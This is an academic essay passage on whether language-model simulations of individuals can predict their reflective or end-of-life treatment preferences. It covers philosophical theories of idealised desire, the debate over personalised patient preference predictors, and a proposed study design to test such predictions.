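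Even if reflection only removed noise, the simulations built so far would probably not predict a person's reflective answers better than one of the person's own present answers does. In standard measurement theory, the correlation between a single answer and the person's error-free answer is the square root of the retest correlation. On the ordered questions in Park and colleagues' study, the retest correlation was 0.76, so a single answer has a correlation of about 0.87 with the person's error-free answer. The simulation's corrected correlation with that answer was 0.74. On yes-or-no questions, the retest correlation was 0.88, which gives 0.94 for the person's own answer, compared with 0.82 for the simulation.

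Goldberg's formulas succeeded partly because formulas of this kind predict a judge's ratings about as well as the judge's own repeated ratings do. Language-model simulations have not predicted people's answers that well so far. They may in time, and the noise-removal argument would then have some force for answers that change when a person is asked again.

A model that removes a person's inconsistencies can still reproduce their stable mistakes. Goldberg quotes two earlier writers who warn that if judges share misconceptions about the information, a model of them will also use a poor strategy. Similarly, if a man opposes assisted dying because he misunderstands the law, a perfectly consistent simulation of him would share his misunderstanding. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less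 likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects historical mistrust of medicine as well as cultural differences. A model trained on their records cannot easily separate these two influences, though a patient who came to trust her doctors might revise a choice made out of mistrust and keep one that came from her culture.

### Which reflective self

Several philosophers have tried to explain why a person's idealised answer matters. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what he would want his actual self to want if he had full information and reasoned without error. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids.

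The informed Lonnie is advising the thirsty one, and Michael Smith later showed why this matters. In his example, a man who has just lost a game of squash is so angry that he will hit his opponent if he goes over to shake hands. A perfectly rational version of him would shake hands, but would advise the angry man to leave. Similarly, a fully informed version of the woman might not fear dying or want a doctor's help, but might still want that help to be available to the woman who is afraid. A researcher who asked a model what an ideal version of her would choose for herself could get a correct answer without learning what that version would want for the actual woman.

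Smith also argued that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. If he is right, everyone would give the same answer to a moral question after ideal reflection, and there would be little reason to simulate each person separately to find it. Separate simulations are useful for this purpose only if people still disagree after reflecting, or if their reflection stops well short of the ideal.

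David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that the idea of a fully informed self is coherent. To compare lives fairly, this self would need to know each from the inside, but some experiences make others impossible. Someone who has lived in a dozen cities can no longer find out what it is like to know only one village. If the self has the experiences one after another, their order may affect its verdict, and if it forgets each one before the next, it is unclear what it is comparing at the end. Rosati added that someone who had absorbed so much might have such a different character that their approval would carry no authority for the original person.

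A proponent of simulation can reply that it would be enough to know what the woman would think after a few good conversations and a week to consider them, even without full information. This avoids the strangest consequences, but someone has to choose the conversations, and the comparison between deliberative polls and talks with a language model suggests that the choice can change the result. If she would say yes after talking to a nurse first and no after talking to a priest first, a simulation could match only one of those answers.

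In 2005, David Enoch asked why philosophers should appeal to idealised attitudes at all. If moral facts are independent of what people think, reflection may help a person detect them, as good light helps her see what is there. Philosophers who hold that what matters for a person depends on her own attitudes cannot give this reason, and Enoch argued that without it their preference for idealised attitudes looks arbitrary. Sobel later replied that information lets a person respond to an option as it really is, so her informed desire is for the option itself and not for a mistaken picture of it.

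The dispute affects what a simulation should aim for. Someone who wants the woman's reflective answer because it is more likely to be correct has no special reason to consult her, and might prefer a panel of well-informed people. Someone who wants it because it is hers already has a strong reason to use her present answer, and the carry-forward baseline may be closer to the target than a prediction of what she would come to think.

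### Whether the woman has to do the reflecting

One objection would apply even to a perfect prediction. On this view, a considered judgment has authority because the person considered it. A friend's correct prediction that someone would consent to something is not that person's consent. Likewise, a correct prediction of what someone would conclude after reflection may lack the authority of a conclusion they reached themselves.

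A simulation's output can be evidence of what the person simulated would conclude on reflection. Similarly, a sensible doctor listens to a husband who says "she'd hate that," even though he is not making his wife's decision. The objection that a prediction is not the person's own judgment is strongest when she could do the reflecting herself, because using the prediction denies her the chance. It is weaker when she is unconscious, because every remaining option depends on someone else's guess.

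A simulation could also help her reflect by showing her the answer it predicts and the considerations behind it, and letting her reject them. Jang and colleagues recommend a similar use of simulated deliberation, which they consider better suited to bringing out arguments than to representing a public. But people readily defend views that someone has falsely presented as their own, so labelling an answer "your reflective view" could create the agreement that appears to confirm it. A chatbot prompted to speak as her wiser self could have the same effect. It would be safer to record her own answer first, then show her arguments from both sides without saying which side the simulation predicts she will accept.

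### Predicting what a patient would want

Doctors and families already have to make this kind of inference. When an adult can no longer decide about treatment, a relative or other surrogate is usually expected to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the standard's counterfactual question of what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if she had the capacity from its ethical claim that others should act on the answer.

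Surrogates often wrongly predict what a patient would choose. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates predicted patients' preferences with 68% accuracy overall. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes surrogates' predictions as only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best.

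In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey a large population about hypothetical medical situations and about their own characteristics, values and experiences, then use the correlations to estimate what a patient would want. Critics objected that even an accurate estimate would fail to respect the patient's autonomy, because it would rely on what similar people want rather than on her own reasons. Some added that patients may care how others decide for them, and might prefer their family's mistaken choice to an algorithm's correct one.

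Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version to meet these objections. They would fine-tune a language model on material from the patient, such as emails, medical records, answers to questionnaires, or choices in a game designed to reveal how she trades values against each other. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how sure she would be about both. Their opening case is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state who left no instructions. Her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A predictor based on demographics might predict that she would refuse tube feeding because most young women like her would, even if her own writing suggests that she would accept it.

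In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that the personalized patient preference predictor (P4) faces a dilemma. If the patient's records contain her own statements about the matter, her family should read those statements, with their dates and context. Fine-tuning removes the context, so the model cannot tell a remark she made as a joke from one she meant. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce a fluent answer, but any success will come from patterns among other people. The original objection to the population-level predictor was that it relied on such patterns. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and presents them word for word, sorted by whether they support or oppose a treatment.

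The dilemma leaves out cases where a transcript neither states nor implies the answer but still helps the model predict it. Park and colleagues' interviews improved predictions in such cases, so a person's life story evidently contains usable information that no single quotation does. But Marchegiani's objection still applies in a narrower form, because to infer the answer from the story, the model has to use general knowledge about what people with similar stories tend to think, and the patient may be an exception.

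Both sides of this debate have cited the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study and misread its headline figure. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Park's simulations predicted preferences with about 85% accuracy, and Marchegiani gives 84%. Their raw accuracy was about two thirds, which makes them a much weaker precedent for decisions about life support.

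In a more direct test, Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues, two of whom had criticised the proposal, built a prototype using somewhat different machine-learning methods and reported an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. They judged that it performed at least as well as typical surrogates. But the 70.6% is for the best version, and the surrogates' 68% comes from studies with different patients and questions, so the small difference is not reliable evidence that the prototype is better. The result is still enough to make the proposal worth taking seriously, particularly for patients who have no relatives.

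In all of these tests, researchers compare predictions with what competent people say about hypothetical situations. Earp and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 reply that predictions for incapacitated patients are very hard to check. There may be no record of the patient's wishes, nobody can ask her, she may die, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. They suggest comparing surrogates and predictors on hypothetical cases and studying people who are close to losing capacity.

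When a healthy person ticks "no" to a feeding tube on a questionnaire, she gives a stated answer. The aim of substituted judgment is to reach the decision she would make in the actual circumstances, presumably after a doctor had explained them and she had talked to her family. A relative or predictor that gets her questionnaire answer wrong might still be right about that decision. We can't tell from the published accuracy figures how often this happens.

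An advance directive, written while the patient still has capacity, is the medical equivalent of the carry-forward baseline, since others later act on what she wrote. *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, by Nathaniel Sharadin, points out that governments or hospitals could give people strong incentives to write one. Other commentators have suggested that a predictor could draft a directive for the patient to correct. This seems the most promising of the proposed uses, because it gives the patient a reason to think about the questions and leaves the final answers to her.

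### A study that could decide the matter

Researchers could test the inference by making twins predict how people will answer after deliberation, before the people deliberate. Most of the components already exist in separate studies. A combined design might look like this:

1. Several hundred people give long interviews and complete surveys, and researchers build a twin of each. The material leaves out the study's questions, which concern about 20 moral issues, some familiar and some new.
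2. Each person answers a random half of the questions, says how sure she is, and answers them again two weeks later.
3. The twins predict every person's answer after deliberation and give a probability for each option. The researchers publish a time-stamped copy of the predictions before the next step.
4. Chance decides who deliberates, with briefings, moderated discussion and experts, and who only answers the questions again at the end.
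5. Everyone then answers all the questions, and does so once more after three months.

Asking only half of the questions at the start allows two comparisons. On those questions, the twins have to beat the carry-forward baseline, which repeats each person's first answer. On the rest, they have to beat the most common answer among people who deliberated, which is the relevant comparison for questions nobody has asked. The group that does not deliberate shows how many answers change without deliberation, and the final round shows whether people keep the views they formed.

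For the questions people had answered, each twin would make two predictions, one with the person's first answers in its prompt and one without. A good forecaster who knew those answers would repeat most of them and depart from one only where a change seemed likely. The score would depend on those departures, and the twin would need to be right in more than half of them. If it were right in 60%, researchers would need about 190 departures to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from a coin toss. A twin that contradicted one answer in ten would reach that number after 1,900 answers, or 190 people answering ten questions each. The number needed is actually higher, because one person's answers are related.

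The twins also need controls. When Jang and colleagues asked their simulated citizens the same questions again, 16% of the answers changed. In other models, between 5% and 30% changed. Researchers should therefore run each prediction several times and give some twins an irrelevant text in place of the briefing. They should also collect predictions from a generic simulation with no personal data. If it did as well as the twins, the success would come from knowing which arguments tend to persuade people, and the interviews would have added nothing.

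The twins might beat the carry-forward baseline only on familiar questions, or only for people who were unsure. A designer could use either result to decide when a delegate should act and when it should ask. If the twins never beat the baseline, their accuracy on present answers would be no reason to prefer them to the person's own first answer.

The same plan would suit medical decisions. Older people who still have decision-making capacity could answer questions about treatment, discuss them with a doctor and their family, and answer again. Before those discussions, a relative and a language-model simulation of the patient would each submit a sealed prediction of the final answers. Researchers could then compare how well the two predictions and the patient's first answers matched the final ones.
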